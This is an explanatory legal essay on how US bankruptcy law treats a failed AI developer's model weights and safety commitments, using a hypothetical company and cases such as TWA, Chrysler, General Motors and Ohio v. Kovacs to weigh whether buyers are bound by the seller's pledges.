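# What happens to AI safety commitments and model weights when a developer becomes insolvent

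## How US bankruptcy treats a failed developer's weights and promises

Model weights are the learned numbers that make a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model work. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Many of the companies that train advanced models also publish voluntary safety pledges. A company might promise, for example, to hold back a model that could help someone make a biological weapon until it has built safeguards. When a developer in the United States becomes insolvent, meaning that it cannot pay its debts, the weights are property that it can sell to pay its creditors. Most of the pledges would not bind the buyer, because they bind only the company that made them, which may soon have no staff, money or model.

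Bankruptcy law largely determines whether a buyer can take the weights without being bound by the developer's promises, but courts have rarely applied it to AI. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026), reported virtually no cases on AI assets as of June 2026. The best-known case, the bankruptcy of the app-building company Builder.ai, reached a Delaware court in June 2025. It mostly concerned alleged fraud and exaggerated claims about the company's AI, so it settled almost nothing about how the law treats weights or promises. In early December 2026, the chatbot company Character.AI was still waiting for a judge to approve its sale. For now, most of the answer must come from general rules in the Bankruptcy Code, which Congress enacted in 1978.

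### Chapter 7, Chapter 11 and the estate

A failing company usually files under one of two chapters of the Bankruptcy Code and is then called the debtor. In Chapter 7, a trustee takes over the company's assets, turns them into cash and distributes the cash to creditors, according to the U.S. Courts' *Process* guide. In Chapter 11, the company tries to keep operating while it works out a plan to repay its creditors, which a judge then confirms or refuses. Its existing managers normally stay in charge, with the powers and duties of a trustee. A judge can replace them for fraud, incompetence or gross mismanagement, but the U.S. Courts' *Chapter 11* guide describes this as rare.

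A company may not survive Chapter 11, even though the process is called reorganization. A Chapter 11 plan can provide for liquidation, and a debtor that cannot reorganize may end up in Chapter 7. The debtor can also ask the court for permission to sell property outside the ordinary course of business, including the whole business. The choice of chapter does change who controls the weights. The managers who made the safety pledges normally keep the weights in Chapter 11, but in Chapter 7 the old directors lose control and the weights pass to an outside trustee, who may never have read the pledges.

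A bankruptcy filing creates an estate, which contains everything the debtor owns at that moment. Section 541, the U.S. Code's *Property of the Estate* section (2023), covers "all legal or equitable interests of the debtor in property," wherever the property is and whoever holds it. The estate therefore includes weights on a cloud provider's servers in another country as well as weights on a machine in the debtor's office. It also includes property the debtor has pledged to a lender, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *United States v. Whiting Pools, Inc.* in 1983. Congress chose to protect lenders by limiting what a trustee may do with their collateral rather than by excluding it from the estate.

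The filing also triggers the automatic stay, which halts lawsuits, collection, foreclosure and repossession over debts that arose before the bankruptcy. A lender with a lien on the weights must ask the judge to lift the stay before seizing them. In the standard example from the U.S. Courts guide, the judge can lift it if the debtor has no equity in the property, because the debt exceeds its value, and does not need the property for an effective reorganization. A developer that hopes to stay in business has nothing to run without its weights, so the lender will struggle to show the second condition until the developer gives up on reorganizing, when it becomes easy to show.

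### Who gets paid, and out of what

Larkfield AI is a hypothetical Delaware company that trained its own large model and sells access to it. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit, in this case the safe development of AI. The company owes $300 million to a lender with a lien on all of Larkfield's assets, including the model's weights. It also owes $20 million in wages and taxes, and $400 million to cloud providers, landlords and other suppliers. It files under Chapter 11 and puts the business up for sale. One bidder offers $500 million and wants no conditions. Another offers $440 million and promises to keep all of Larkfield's safety commitments.

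The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Czyzewski v. Jevic Holding Corp.* (2017) sets out the order in which the proceeds are distributed. Secured creditors, who have a claim on particular property, are paid first from the proceeds of that property. Certain wage and tax claims come next, then general unsecured creditors such as suppliers. Shareholders receive nothing until all these claims are paid in full.

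These figures leave out the costs of the case itself, which in practice are also paid before the suppliers. At $500 million, Larkfield's lender takes $300 million, workers and tax authorities take $20 million, and the remaining $180 million gives suppliers 45 cents on each dollar they are owed. At $440 million, the lender, workers and tax authorities are still paid in full, but suppliers share only $120 million, or 30 cents on the dollar. Shareholders get nothing in either case. The suppliers therefore bear the whole $60 million cost of keeping safety promises they didn't make. They are also well placed to object. In a Chapter 11 case, the U.S. Trustee, a Justice Department official who monitors bankruptcies, ordinarily appoints a committee of the creditors with the seven largest unsecured claims, and that committee can hire lawyers and investigate the debtor.

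*Jevic* also makes it hard to get around the order of payment by agreement. *Supreme Court's Jevic Opinion Affirms Central Role of Priority Structure*, a Temple Law article by a professor who filed a brief supporting the truck drivers in the case, puts their priority wage claims at about $8.3 million. The company's shareholders and senior lenders reached a settlement with the creditors' committee that skipped the drivers and ended the case. The Court ruled that a judge could not approve such a dismissal without the consent of the skipped creditors. By the same logic, Larkfield and its lender would struggle to set aside part of the sale price for safety work over the suppliers' objection. Accepting the lower bid is different because it leaves the order of payment intact and only reduces the amount distributed.

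On the usual view, Larkfield's managers could not choose the lower bid, because they must get the most money they can. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Weintraub* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that a trustee "has the duty to maximize the value of the estate," and bankruptcy courts have repeated the phrase ever since. Hampson (2025), in *Bankruptcy Fiduciaries*, argues that those courts have applied it too broadly. *Weintraub* was a Chapter 7 case, and the Court took the duty from a provision that requires Chapter 7 trustees to turn the estate into money. That provision does not apply in Chapter 11, where Hampson thinks the job is to preserve the business while the parties negotiate a plan.

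Hampson's second argument rests on 28 U.S.C. § 959(b), a federal statute outside the Code. It requires a debtor in possession to manage property "according to the requirements of the valid laws of the State," as an owner outside bankruptcy would have to. Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance profit against the public benefit, so on this reading Larkfield's managers would have to keep doing so after the company files for bankruptcy.

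The argument is serious, but it has gaps that Hampson acknowledges. Several courts have held that the neighboring subsection, which allows suits against trustees over how they run the business, does not extend to breaches of fiduciary duty. One could reasonably read both subsections as covering only what a trustee owes to outsiders. Hampson also accepts that a debtor's special duties cannot alter the Code's constraints on sales. The idea of preserving a business for a plan barely applies to a company that is selling everything in a few weeks, which looks much more like the liquidation in *Weintraub*.

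Courts look for the "highest and best" offer in a sale, so they can accept a lower bid. But Hampson finds that when judges decide which bid is best, they most commonly consider financial risk, such as a clause that lets the bidder walk away or doubts about whether it can pay. Larkfield's second bidder could easily justify its lower bid if the first bidder's financing were shaky. If both can pay, the second bidder has to persuade the judge that a safety promise is worth $60 million to the estate.

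### What the weights are in law

No statute gives model weights their own legal category. The law firm Baker Donelson, in an alert also titled *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, describes them as "commonly protected, if at all, as trade secrets." A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it, and the holder keeps the right only by taking reasonable steps to keep it secret. The firm points out that distressed companies often cut security staff and spending, and they may then struggle to prove that they took those steps. Security lapses that weaken the legal right also make the weights easier to copy.

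A trustee has some duty to prevent this. The U.S. Trustee Program, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcy trustees, advises those in Chapter 7 cases to check quickly for assets that need immediate protection from theft or damage. It gives the example of a business with valuable inventory, where the trustee may need to change the locks. The equivalent for weights is to cut off login credentials and account for every copy, which takes technical help that a trustee may not have on the first day.

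Copyright is a less certain basis. In 2025 a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work with no human author cannot be copyrighted. That case concerned a machine's output, but a challenger could try to extend the reasoning to weights, because an automated process sets their values during training. A developer would answer that people chose the data and the design. The Code does not settle the matter, because its definition of intellectual property covers trade secrets, patents and copyrighted works only to the extent that other law protects them.

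The weights still become part of the estate, because Section 541 covers all of the debtor's property, whether or not it counts as intellectual property. Weak legal protection does lower their price, as Morgan Lewis notes, because a buyer pays less for something it cannot stop others from using.

Many AI companies do not fully own the models they use. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, distinguishes companies that fine-tune a licensed model (train another firm's base model further for a particular use) from companies that only pay for access to a model someone else operates. A company that only has access has no weights to sell. One that fine-tunes may hold its own adjusted weights, but its right to use or transfer them still depends on the base model's license, because a bankruptcy filing does not enlarge the debtor's rights. The paper deliberately leaves out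 companies that both develop and provide their own models, as Larkfield does. These companies matter most for safety because the firms that train the most capable models from scratch have made the most far-reaching pledges.

Suppose, though, that Larkfield also sells a medical assistant that it fine-tuned from another firm's base model. The license is probably an executory contract, meaning both sides still have important duties to perform. A debtor can usually keep such contracts or transfer them to a buyer, even if the contract forbids a transfer. Section 365(c) makes an exception where other law excuses the counterparty from dealing with anyone but the debtor, and courts have applied this exception to nonexclusive patent and copyright licenses. In the Third Circuit, which includes Delaware, and in three other federal circuits, a debtor that could not transfer the license without consent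 cannot keep it either, even for its own use. The First and Fifth Circuits block the debtor only if it actually intends to transfer the license.

The owner of the base model may therefore have a veto over who gets the medical assistant, and can charge for its consent or attach conditions. Baker Donelson notes that some licenses for openly available models already restrict how people may use them, and that a sale may trigger termination or renegotiation. A licensor worried about misuse could use that leverage for safety. Nobody has comparable leverage over the main model, which Larkfield trained itself.

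### Four kinds of promise

Larkfield has four obligations that people might loosely call safety commitments. They differ in who can enforce them, so bankruptcy affects them differently.

In a safety framework on its website, Larkfield pledges not to deploy a model above a certain level of risk without specified safeguards. The framework is addressed to the public at large, and nobody signed it or paid for it. Some real pledges have an explicit end point. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, committed to preserve the weights of its publicly released models "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company" (quoted in Haggstrom, *On model weight preservation*). That pledge does not guarantee what happens to the weights after the company ceases to exist.

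Under a signed testing agreement, Larkfield gives an outside evaluator access to each new model 30 days before release, and the evaluator tests the model for dangerous capabilities and reports what it finds. Because each side still owes the other work, this too is probably an executory contract, and the court can let Larkfield stop performing it. This step is called rejection, and it counts as a breach.

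Larkfield's settlement with the state ended a lawsuit in which an attorney general accused the company of exposing teenagers to harm. A judge approved the terms and entered them as an order that requires Larkfield to verify users' ages and pay for a yearly safety audit. If Larkfield disobeys, the state can go back to the judge, who can punish the company for contempt.

Larkfield's statutory duty comes from a state law, not from an agreement it made. The law requires every company that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Section 959(b) applies more straightforwardly here than it does to directors' duties, because this law plainly governs how an owner runs its business. Larkfield would therefore have to keep obeying it while in Chapter 11. Whether the buyer must obey it after the sale depends on whom the law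 covers, and a company does not train a model by buying a finished one.

Bankruptcy law sorts obligations mainly by whether someone can turn them into money. The Code defines a claim as a right to payment, or a right to another remedy for a breach that also gives rise to a right to payment. The evaluator may have such a claim if Larkfield breaks the testing agreement, and the state may have one for unpaid penalties. A member of the public who felt safer because of the deployment pledge will usually have no claim, and therefore no vote on a Chapter 11 plan and no place in the order of payment. Yet the pledge may have been the most important of the four for everyone outside the company.

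There are three views of what happens to these obligations when the weights are sold. On the clean-title view, a free-and-clear sale, in which the court removes other people's interests from the property, gives the buyer the weights and leaves the promises with Larkfield. On the public-law view, the most important promises are legal duties that bind whoever holds and runs the model, regardless of the sale documents. On the conditional-sale view, the debtor, the regulators or the judge can make the buyer's acceptance of the promises a term of the sale. The views differ on whether a safety obligation attaches to the model and the business of running it, or only to the company that accepted it.

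## The view that a buyer takes the weights without the pledges

Debtors, buyers and restructuring lawyers have good reason to favor the clean-title view, because a buyer pays more when it knows exactly which obligations come with the property. They argue that a safety pledge is a company's promise about its own conduct, so it never attached to the weights. They also argue that if some other obligation did attach, a bankruptcy court could usually remove it and leave its holder with a claim on the sale price. The case law strongly supports them on the pledges that developers publish on their websites, but it gives buyers much less protection from claims by people whom the model injures.

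### From motion to closing

Under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, a debtor can sell its whole business in weeks, without waiting for creditors to vote on a Chapter 11 plan. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, described one such sale in *In re Motors Liquidation Co* (2016). General Motors filed for bankruptcy on June 1, 2009, and the same day filed a motion to sell most of its business to a new company owned mainly by the U.S. Treasury. It attached a 103-page draft agreement and a 30-page draft order. The judge told it to mail notice to everyone known to have asserted a claim or lien on the assets, and to publish notice in major newspapers. Objections were due by June 19. The judge heard more than 850 of them over three days and approved the sale on July 5. The parties closed it on July 10, after the company had spent forty days in bankruptcy.

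General Motors had only one plausible buyer, but a debtor normally holds an auction. The first bidder, or stalking horse, signs an agreement that sets the minimum price, and the debtor then invites better offers under court-approved rules. Trans World Airlines (TWA) sold itself to American Airlines this way in 2001. American agreed to buy TWA's assets on January 9, subject to an auction, and TWA filed for bankruptcy the next day. When bidding closed on February 28, nobody else had made an offer that met the rules, so TWA's board accepted American's $742 million. Chrysler's auction in 2009 also drew no rival bids. If Larkfield's auction drew no qualifying rival bids, and the stalking horse had offered no safety terms, no bid with such terms would reach the judge.

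Larkfield's lender could also bid, and it would not need cash, because Section 363(k) lets a secured creditor make a credit bid, paying by reducing what the debtor owes it. A lender that won this way would own the weights without ever having published a safety pledge.

The judge must then decide whether there is a good business reason to sell now instead of through a plan. This test comes from a 1983 case about Lionel Corporation, which the Second Circuit's *In re Chrysler, LLC* (2009) summarizes. The judge considers how much of the estate the asset makes up, how soon a plan is likely, how the price compares with appraisals and, perhaps most importantly, whether the asset is losing value. Lionel lost because the shares it was trying to sell were holding their value and its only reason for selling was its creditors' insistence. Chrysler won easily because its factories were idle and the bankruptcy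 judge found that it was losing nearly $100 million in value each day. The sale would bring in $2 billion, while an expert estimated that immediate liquidation would bring in between nothing and $800 million.

Larkfield would probably meet the test, because the price of the weights falls as competitors release better models, and Larkfield still has to pay for servers and staff while it waits. None of the listed factors concerns what a buyer will do with the asset. A judge could consider safety, since the list is not exclusive, but the test is meant to serve the debtor, its creditors and its shareholders.

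The judge must also find that the sale is in the creditors' best interest and that the buyer acted in good faith, according to vLex's practice guide *Use, Sale or Lease of Assets or Property*. Under section 363(m), a reversal on appeal does not affect the validity of a sale to a good-faith buyer unless a court has put the sale on hold during the appeal. The buyer keeps this protection even if it knew about the appeal, but can lose the protection by failing to raise it in time. This is because the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that section 363(m) does not limit the courts' jurisdiction, as the law firm Bernstein-Burkley (2023) explains.

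Objectors therefore have very little time. In Chrysler's case, the bankruptcy judge approved the sale on June 1, the appeals court affirmed on June 5, and the sale closed on June 10, after the Supreme Court refused to delay it further. Some pension funds still asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Justice Department opposed them in its brief, *Indiana State Police Pension Trust v. Chrysler LLC*, arguing that under section 363(m) nobody could now undo the sale. A sale of weights would be even harder to reverse in practice, because the buyer could copy the files and a court that ordered their return could not be sure of getting every copy back.

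### What a court can remove from the property

Section 363(f) allows a sale "free and clear of any interest in such property" that belongs to someone other than the estate. The court needs to find only one of five conditions for each interest:

1. Law outside bankruptcy would allow a sale free of the interest.
2. The holder of the interest consents.
3. The interest is a lien, and the price is greater than the total value of all liens on the property.
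4. There is a genuine dispute about the interest.
5. A court could make the holder accept money in place of the interest.

Larkfield's lender is a simple case because its $300 million lien is clearly an interest and a price of $500 million meets the third condition. The buyer gets the weights without the lien, and the lender gets paid from the proceeds.

Obligations that are not liens are harder to classify, because the Code never defines "interest." Some bankruptcy courts have read the word narrowly, to mean rights in the property itself, such as liens and mortgages. In 1987 a court in Ohio reasoned that people with injury claims have no specific interest in a debtor's property, so section 363(f) does not apply to their claims. Other courts have read "interest" broadly, to cover any obligation that arises from the property.

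Buyers care about this dispute because of successor liability. A company that buys another company's assets usually does not take on its debts. *In re Grumman Olson Industries, Inc* (Oetken, 2012), a New York federal district court decision, lists four traditional exceptions. The buyer is liable if it agreed to take on the debts, the deal is really a merger, the buyer merely continues the old company, or the deal is a fraud. New Jersey adds a fifth exception for buyers that keep selling the same product line. As of 1998, thirteen jurisdictions with 43 percent of the U.S. population followed that rule or a similar one. A company that bought Larkfield's weights, hired its engineers and kept selling the same model under the same name would be an obvious target for such claims, though on the broad reading the bankruptcy court can protect it.

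The leading case for the broad reading is *In re Trans World Airlines, Inc* (Fuentes, 2003), a Third Circuit decision on TWA's sale to American. Third Circuit rulings bind bankruptcy courts in Delaware. Two groups had objected to the sale. One was a group of flight attendants who had sued in the 1970s because TWA put them on leave as soon as they became pregnant. TWA settled in 1995 by promising ten travel vouchers for each covered pregnancy. About 2,053 women received an average of 25 vouchers each, and most were saving them for long trips in retirement. The other group had 29 discrimination charges pending with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The sale order freed American from both sets of claims.

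The Third Circuit upheld the order. It held that the claims arose from the property sold, because TWA would not have employed flight attendants if it had not invested in an airline. It also noted that the third condition applies when "such interest is a lien", which implies that some interests are not liens. The court found the fifth condition met because a voucher represents a seat that has a price, and because damages could satisfy the discrimination charges even if the EEOC was seeking an injunction. It also thought it unfair to let these claimants pursue American while creditors with higher priority could be paid only from the sale price.

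The link between the claims and the property is very loose. If it is enough that the company could not have been in that business without the property, almost any claim against a company arises from something it owned. A person harmed by advice from Larkfield's model would have a claim much more closely tied to the weights than the vouchers were to TWA's planes. The decision also shows that a court-approved settlement of a civil rights case does not always bind the buyer. It leaves open whether Larkfield's settlement with the state would, because a state enforcing its own laws has powers that the flight attendants did not have.

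In the Chrysler case, people with existing injury claims made a better argument for the narrow reading. They noted that a confirmed Chapter 11 plan frees property from "all claims and interests" under section 1141(c), while section 363(f) refers only to interests. Congress might well have wanted to protect injury claims in a quick sale, where creditors get no vote. The Second Circuit (2009) rejected the argument. It noted that the two sections differ in many other ways, and that courts already read section 1141(c) to remove liens, which are not listed there. It therefore thought it sensible to read the two sections consistently, and it followed the Third Circuit.

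That ruling is no longer binding. In December 2009 the Supreme Court vacated the judgment and told the Second Circuit to dismiss the case as moot, which it did in *In re Chrysler LLC et al* (2010), though the sale stood. In the General Motors case in 2016, the Second Circuit again accepted the broad reading, but only for obligations that count as claims and arise from what the debtor did before bankruptcy.

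Restructuring lawyers welcomed the TWA ruling. The law firm Simpson Thacher expected the greater certainty to produce "more and higher bids." Scholars have been less happy. The Second Circuit cited a 2002 article by George Kuney to show that the broad reading was dominant, but the article's title begins with "Misinterpreting," which suggests that Kuney disagreed with that reading. *Successor Liability Issues Within § 363(f)*, a later article, cites a 2010 paper by Rachel Corcoran that rejects the broad reading outright. Still, a company that files in Delaware, as Larkfield probably would, can rely on the broad reading.

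### Why there may be nothing to remove

A buyer may not need section 363(f) to take the weights free of a voluntary pledge. The section covers only interests that belong to someone other than the estate, and it is hard to say who holds Larkfield's promise not to deploy dangerous models. Unlike the flight attendants, who had a signed settlement and a known number of vouchers, members of the public have only a web page and usually no claim.

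Successor liability does not help them either. It makes a buyer responsible for obligations that someone could have enforced against the seller. If nobody could have sued Larkfield for breaking the pledge, the buyer inherits no liability for it, even if the buyer is plainly a continuation of the old company. A court might decide that a particular pledge was a contract, which would give someone a claim, but the buyer could then ask for a sale free and clear of that claim.

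It is therefore hard to hold the buyer to the pledge. If the pledge is not an interest in the weights, it stays with Larkfield, and if it is, the court can remove it by finding that any one of the five conditions is met. To survive the sale, a promise would have to attach to the property, be something that money cannot replace, and meet none of the other four conditions.

Some promises about land survive a bankruptcy sale. DailyDAC, a publication about distressed businesses, describes a case in which the new owner of a golf course wanted to build something else there. Nearby homeowners sued, and the Eighth Circuit let them enforce an implied covenant restricting the land to use as a golf course, despite the broad language of the sale order. In another case, a city kept its right to approve the operator of a car dealership, even though the sale order expressly removed it.

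Land law has long recognized promises that bind later owners. A rule that whoever owns a model's weights must test them before release would work similarly, but the law has nothing comparable for model weights. A developer cannot create such a promise just by publishing a policy about its own behavior.

So the dispute over the word "interest" matters much less for pledges than for injured customers. Even if every court adopted the narrow reading, the buyer would not have to keep Larkfield's public promises. It would only lose some protection against claims from people who already had enforceable rights.

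One part of the argument for clean title does not carry over well to AI safety. In both the TWA and Chrysler cases, the courts stressed that the objectors would have gained nothing by blocking the sale, because the company would have been broken up and they would have been unsecured creditors with little or nothing to collect. But people who fear that a model is dangerous may be better off if no sale happens. If nobody buys Larkfield's weights and someone securely deletes them, the creditors lose money, but the model no longer poses a risk to the public. The Code sets an order for paying creditors but gives the judge no equivalent rule for weighing that risk.

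### What the safer bid costs

With Larkfield's bids at $500 million and $440 million, the suppliers bear the whole cost of the safety conditions. If both bids were lower, the same $60 million gap would fall mostly or entirely on other people:

| Bid without conditions | Bid with safety conditions | Lender's loss | Workers' and tax authorities' loss | Suppliers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $440 million | $0 | $0 | $60 million |
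| $330 million | $270 million | $30 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| $280 million | $220 million | $60 million | $0 | $0 |

*The loss is what each group gives up if the court accepts the lower bid. The figures leave out the costs of the case.*

Chrysler's case resembled the one in the bottom row. Its senior lenders received the entire $2 billion and were still owed about $4.9 billion, while everyone else could expect little or nothing from the liquidation. The lender has much more say in that situation. A price of $280 million does not meet the third condition if the court measures the lien by the $300 million owed, so the debtor would normally seek the lender's consent.

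This could make the safer bid easier to accept. At these prices the suppliers get nothing either way, so a lender that cared about safety, or about its reputation, could approve the lower bid at its own expense. If there were several lenders, their loan agreements might let the majority decide for all of them. Chrysler's lenders consented this way, and the Second Circuit held that the decision bound the Indiana pension funds, which had opposed it.

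If the bids are $500 million and $440 million, Larkfield needs to show that the lower one is "otherwise better," most likely by raising doubts about whether the higher bidder can pay. Suppose customers would leave if the $500 million deal collapsed, and Larkfield could then sell for only $380 million. The two bids would be worth the same on average if the higher bidder had a 50 percent chance of closing. The judge would therefore need very serious doubts about the higher bidder to choose the lower bid on this ground alone.

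The second bidder could also waive a debt that Larkfield owes it. Suppose the bidder is a cloud provider owed $134 million of the $400 million that Larkfield owes suppliers. If it waives that debt, the remaining suppliers are owed $266 million and share the same $120 million, so they receive 45 cents on the dollar, as they would have from the higher bid. The cloud provider pays for the safety conditions by giving up the roughly $60 million it would have received if the higher bid had won.

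Courts do accept arguments of this kind. The American Bankruptcy Institute describes an auction that a group of creditors won with a bid of $180,000. Company insiders later offered as much as $220,000, but the bankruptcy court approved the creditors' bid, reasoning that the creditors would contribute recoveries to the estate and that the insiders had broken the auction rules. The district court dismissed the insiders' appeal under section 363(m).

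The court accepted a price 18 percent lower in that case, while Larkfield's second bid is only 12 percent lower. But the court based its decision on the estate's money and the fairness of the auction. A safety condition could matter in the same way if it saved time. If Larkfield loses $20 million a month and a state attorney general is ready to fight the unconditional sale for three months, the delay would cancel out the higher bid's $60 million advantage. Without such a benefit, the clean-title view is probably right that the judge would choose the higher bid.

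### People whom the sale order does not bind

A free-and-clear order gives a buyer less protection against people who had no real chance to object to the sale. In 2002, General Motors approved an ignition switch for production that had never passed its tests. A driver's knee could knock the key out of position, which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. The new company that bought GM's assets in the 2009 bankruptcy sale did not begin recalling the cars until February 2014. When owners and accident victims sued, it argued that the sale order protected it.

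The Second Circuit agreed that the order covered claims for accidents before the closing and for owners' economic losses from the defect. But it refused to enforce the order against the people with those claims. The old company knew or should have known about the defect, and federal law required it to keep the names and addresses of its cars' first buyers. The constitutional right to due process therefore required it to notify them directly, not just through a newspaper.

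The new company replied that these owners would have lost anyway, since the judge had rejected everyone else's objections to the free-and-clear terms. The court was not convinced, because the sale was negotiated and some objectors had won concessions they had no legal right to. State attorneys general, for example, had persuaded the new company to accept claims under lemon laws, which protect people who buy defective cars. General Motors (2017) asked whether a good-faith buyer should lose its protection because the seller failed to give notice, but the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

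The law firm Paul Hastings warned buyers that the seller usually handles the notice, but the buyer may end up with the liability. Larkfield would have email addresses for most of its customers. If its staff knew that the model sometimes gave dangerous medical advice, a buyer would want Larkfield to disclose this and write to the affected customers before the sale. Otherwise, customers who had already been harmed might be able to sue the buyer. The buyer therefore has a financial reason to ask for Larkfield's internal test results. Proper notice doesn't help someone who merely relied on the safety pledge, because it only protects claims that people already have.

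People injured after the sale are in an even stronger position. The truck-body maker Grumman Olson filed for bankruptcy in 2002, and a predecessor of Morgan Olson bought some of its assets in 2003. In 2008 Denise Frederico, a FedEx employee, hit a telephone pole while driving a truck that Grumman Olson had allegedly built in 1994. She and her husband sued Morgan Olson in New Jersey. The sale order was broad enough to cover their claim, but Judge Oetken refused to enforce it against them. They could not have been given notice in 2003, because nobody could have known they would ever have a claim. His ruling let the lawsuit proceed but did not decide whether Morgan Olson was liable.

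This rule would matter most for copies of the model that Larkfield handed over before the sale, such as one that a hospital runs on its own computers. These copies are like the truck because the old company made them and the buyer may never have touched them. If the buyer runs the model itself, an injured user can usually sue the buyer for its own conduct without relying on successor liability.

No sale order protects a buyer from claims over what it does later. In the General Motors case, the Second Circuit held that the sale order did not cover the new company's own wrongdoing, and gave the example of misleading the public about the safety of old cars. A buyer that left Larkfield's safety pledge on the website while ignoring it could face a similar accusation. A buyer that does not intend to keep the pledge would be safest taking it down.

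*The New Distressed Asset*, from the law firm Spencer Fane, makes the same point about copyright. It argues that a sale order may protect a buyer from claims over how the debtor trained a model, but that using the model afterward is the buyer's own act. It calls the exact reach of the protection unsettled.

Judge Richard Posner explained the reason for such limits in a 1994 case that Oetken quotes. If a bankruptcy court could do anything that raised the sale price, it could "immunize" buyers "from all state and federal laws" that made the property less valuable. Property would then be worth more because its owner had gone bankrupt. Even Chrysler's sale order contained an exception for "police and regulatory" matters, although the Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York later had to schedule a trial to decide what the exception meant. A buyer that drops Larkfield's pledge and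 releases a dangerous model can therefore still face legal consequences, but only if a law forbids the release or someone is injured and can sue.

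## The view that public law binds whoever holds the weights

State attorneys general and regulators can accept most of buyers' arguments about pledges and still reject their conclusion. Safety laws regulate what a company does, so they apply to anyone who starts doing it. A company that buys a chemical plant must meet the pollution limits from its first day, although it never promised to. Likewise, a company that buys Larkfield's model and offers it to teenagers must obey the laws on products for teenagers. Because this duty comes from the buyer's own conduct after the sale, the state does not have to show that the buyer is Larkfield's successor, and the court has nothing to remove under Section 363(f).

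Such a law would also change the auction. Larkfield's second bidder offered $60 million less because it planned to keep commitments that the first bidder could ignore. If the law required everyone to maintain the same safeguards, and they cost both bidders the same, the first bidder would also lower its offer to about $440 million. The suppliers would still receive less, but the judge would no longer have to choose between paying them more and protecting the public.

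### Enforcing the law during the bankruptcy

Until the sale closes, Larkfield still holds the weights, and section 959(b) requires it to keep obeying state law. For instance, it cannot skip a required incident report to save money for its creditors.

Section 959(b) covers how a debtor manages and operates property, which may not include selling it. In *Chrome Holding Co* (2025), the court made that distinction when it approved the sale of the genetic-testing company 23andMe. If other judges agree, a state could use the section to control how Larkfield runs the model before the sale, but not to stop the sale. Larkfield's duty under the section might also weaken if it shut down its service and merely stored the weights until a buyer arrived, when it would have the fewest staff to guard them.

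Governments can enforce these duties through section 362(b)(4) of the Bankruptcy Code, an exception to the automatic stay. It lets a government start or continue a case under its police and regulatory power, meaning its authority to protect public health, safety and welfare. Courts ask whether the government is protecting the public or mainly pursuing its own financial interest in the debtor's property. In 1998 Congress extended the exception to the international body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention.

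Section 362(b)(4) lets the government enforce an order to do something or stop doing it during a bankruptcy, but not collect a money judgment. Kentucky is suing Character.AI for damages and an injunction that would change the company's practices, according to Mondaq. If the company went bankrupt, Kentucky could still pursue the injunction and have a court decide how much the company owes. To collect, the state would have to file a claim in the bankruptcy like other creditors.

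A state can enforce some orders against a bankrupt company even when they are very expensive to obey. In *Penn Terra* (1984), the Third Circuit let Pennsylvania keep trying to enforce a consent order that a coal company had signed before filing for bankruptcy, which required it to repair its mining sites. If Larkfield stopped checking users' ages during its bankruptcy, the attorney general could likewise ask the state judge to hold the company in contempt.

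### What *Ohio v. Kovacs* left standing

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985) is the leading case on whether such an order outlasts a bankruptcy. William Kovacs ran a company that operated a hazardous waste site in Hamilton, Ohio. The state sued, and in 1979 Kovacs signed a settlement that a court entered as a judgment, much like Larkfield's. It required him to stop polluting, remove certain wastes and pay $75,000 for harm to wildlife. When he failed to comply, Ohio had a court appoint a receiver, an outsider who took over the site and Kovacs's other assets to do the cleanup. Kovacs then filed for personal bankruptcy.

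The Court held unanimously that the cleanup order had become a debt that bankruptcy could wipe out. Kovacs no longer controlled the site, so the receiver wanted only money from him to pay for the work. Ohio argued that a duty to clean up was not a debt. But it conceded that bankruptcy could wipe out the order to pay $75,000, and the Court saw little reason to treat the cleanup order differently, since both were remedies for a breach of Ohio law.

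The ruling was narrow. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Ohio v. Kovacs*, the state could still prosecute Kovacs, bankruptcy would not wipe out a fine or penalty, and the part of the order that prohibited further pollution survived. The Court also said that anyone in possession of the site, including a person who bought it from the bankruptcy trustee, had to comply with Ohio's environmental laws. This last point is probably the best support for the public-law view in any Supreme Court decision, although no buyer was before the Court to dispute it.

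Later courts have limited *Kovacs* further by asking whether the state could demand payment instead of performance. In 1993 the Third Circuit held that New Jersey's order to clean up a waste pit was not a claim, even though the debtor, Torwico Electronics, had left the site. The Seventh Circuit ruled similarly in 2009 on Apex Oil, which no longer refined oil and would have had to pay a contractor about $150 million for the cleanup. On this reasoning, Larkfield's duty to verify ages is not a claim. The yearly audit probably isn't one either, even though Larkfield has to pay the auditor. Any penalties it already owes are claims.

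A state can weaken its position by bringing in a receiver. If the attorney general had one take over Larkfield's servers and hire the auditors, Larkfield could comply only by paying, and the order would start to resemble the one in *Kovacs*.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, concurring in *Ohio v. Kovacs*, wrote that a state may still have a claim on the debtor's assets, and that state law determines whether that claim is secured by a lien. A legislature could therefore give the state a lien on a model for the cost of making it safe. But a court can sell property free of a lien if the price is high enough, so the lien would bring in money without changing what the buyer does.

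The Code does not give a discharge to a liquidating company, so the settlement would remain in force against Larkfield if it sold everything and liquidated. Larkfield would then have no model to run, so in practice the state would need some way to reach the buyer.

### A waste site and a copied file

The owner of a leaking waste site can break the law by doing nothing, but model weights on a disconnected drive harm nobody until someone runs, releases or steals them. Most safety duties would therefore apply only once the buyer used the model, and a buyer that only stored the weights might owe the public very little.

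A law can regulate possession directly, though. With narrow exceptions, a laboratory in the United States must register with the federal government before holding anthrax bacteria. A company that bought such a laboratory out of bankruptcy would have to register too. If a law treated the weights of dangerous models the same way, the reasoning in *Kovacs* would apply to them almost unchanged.

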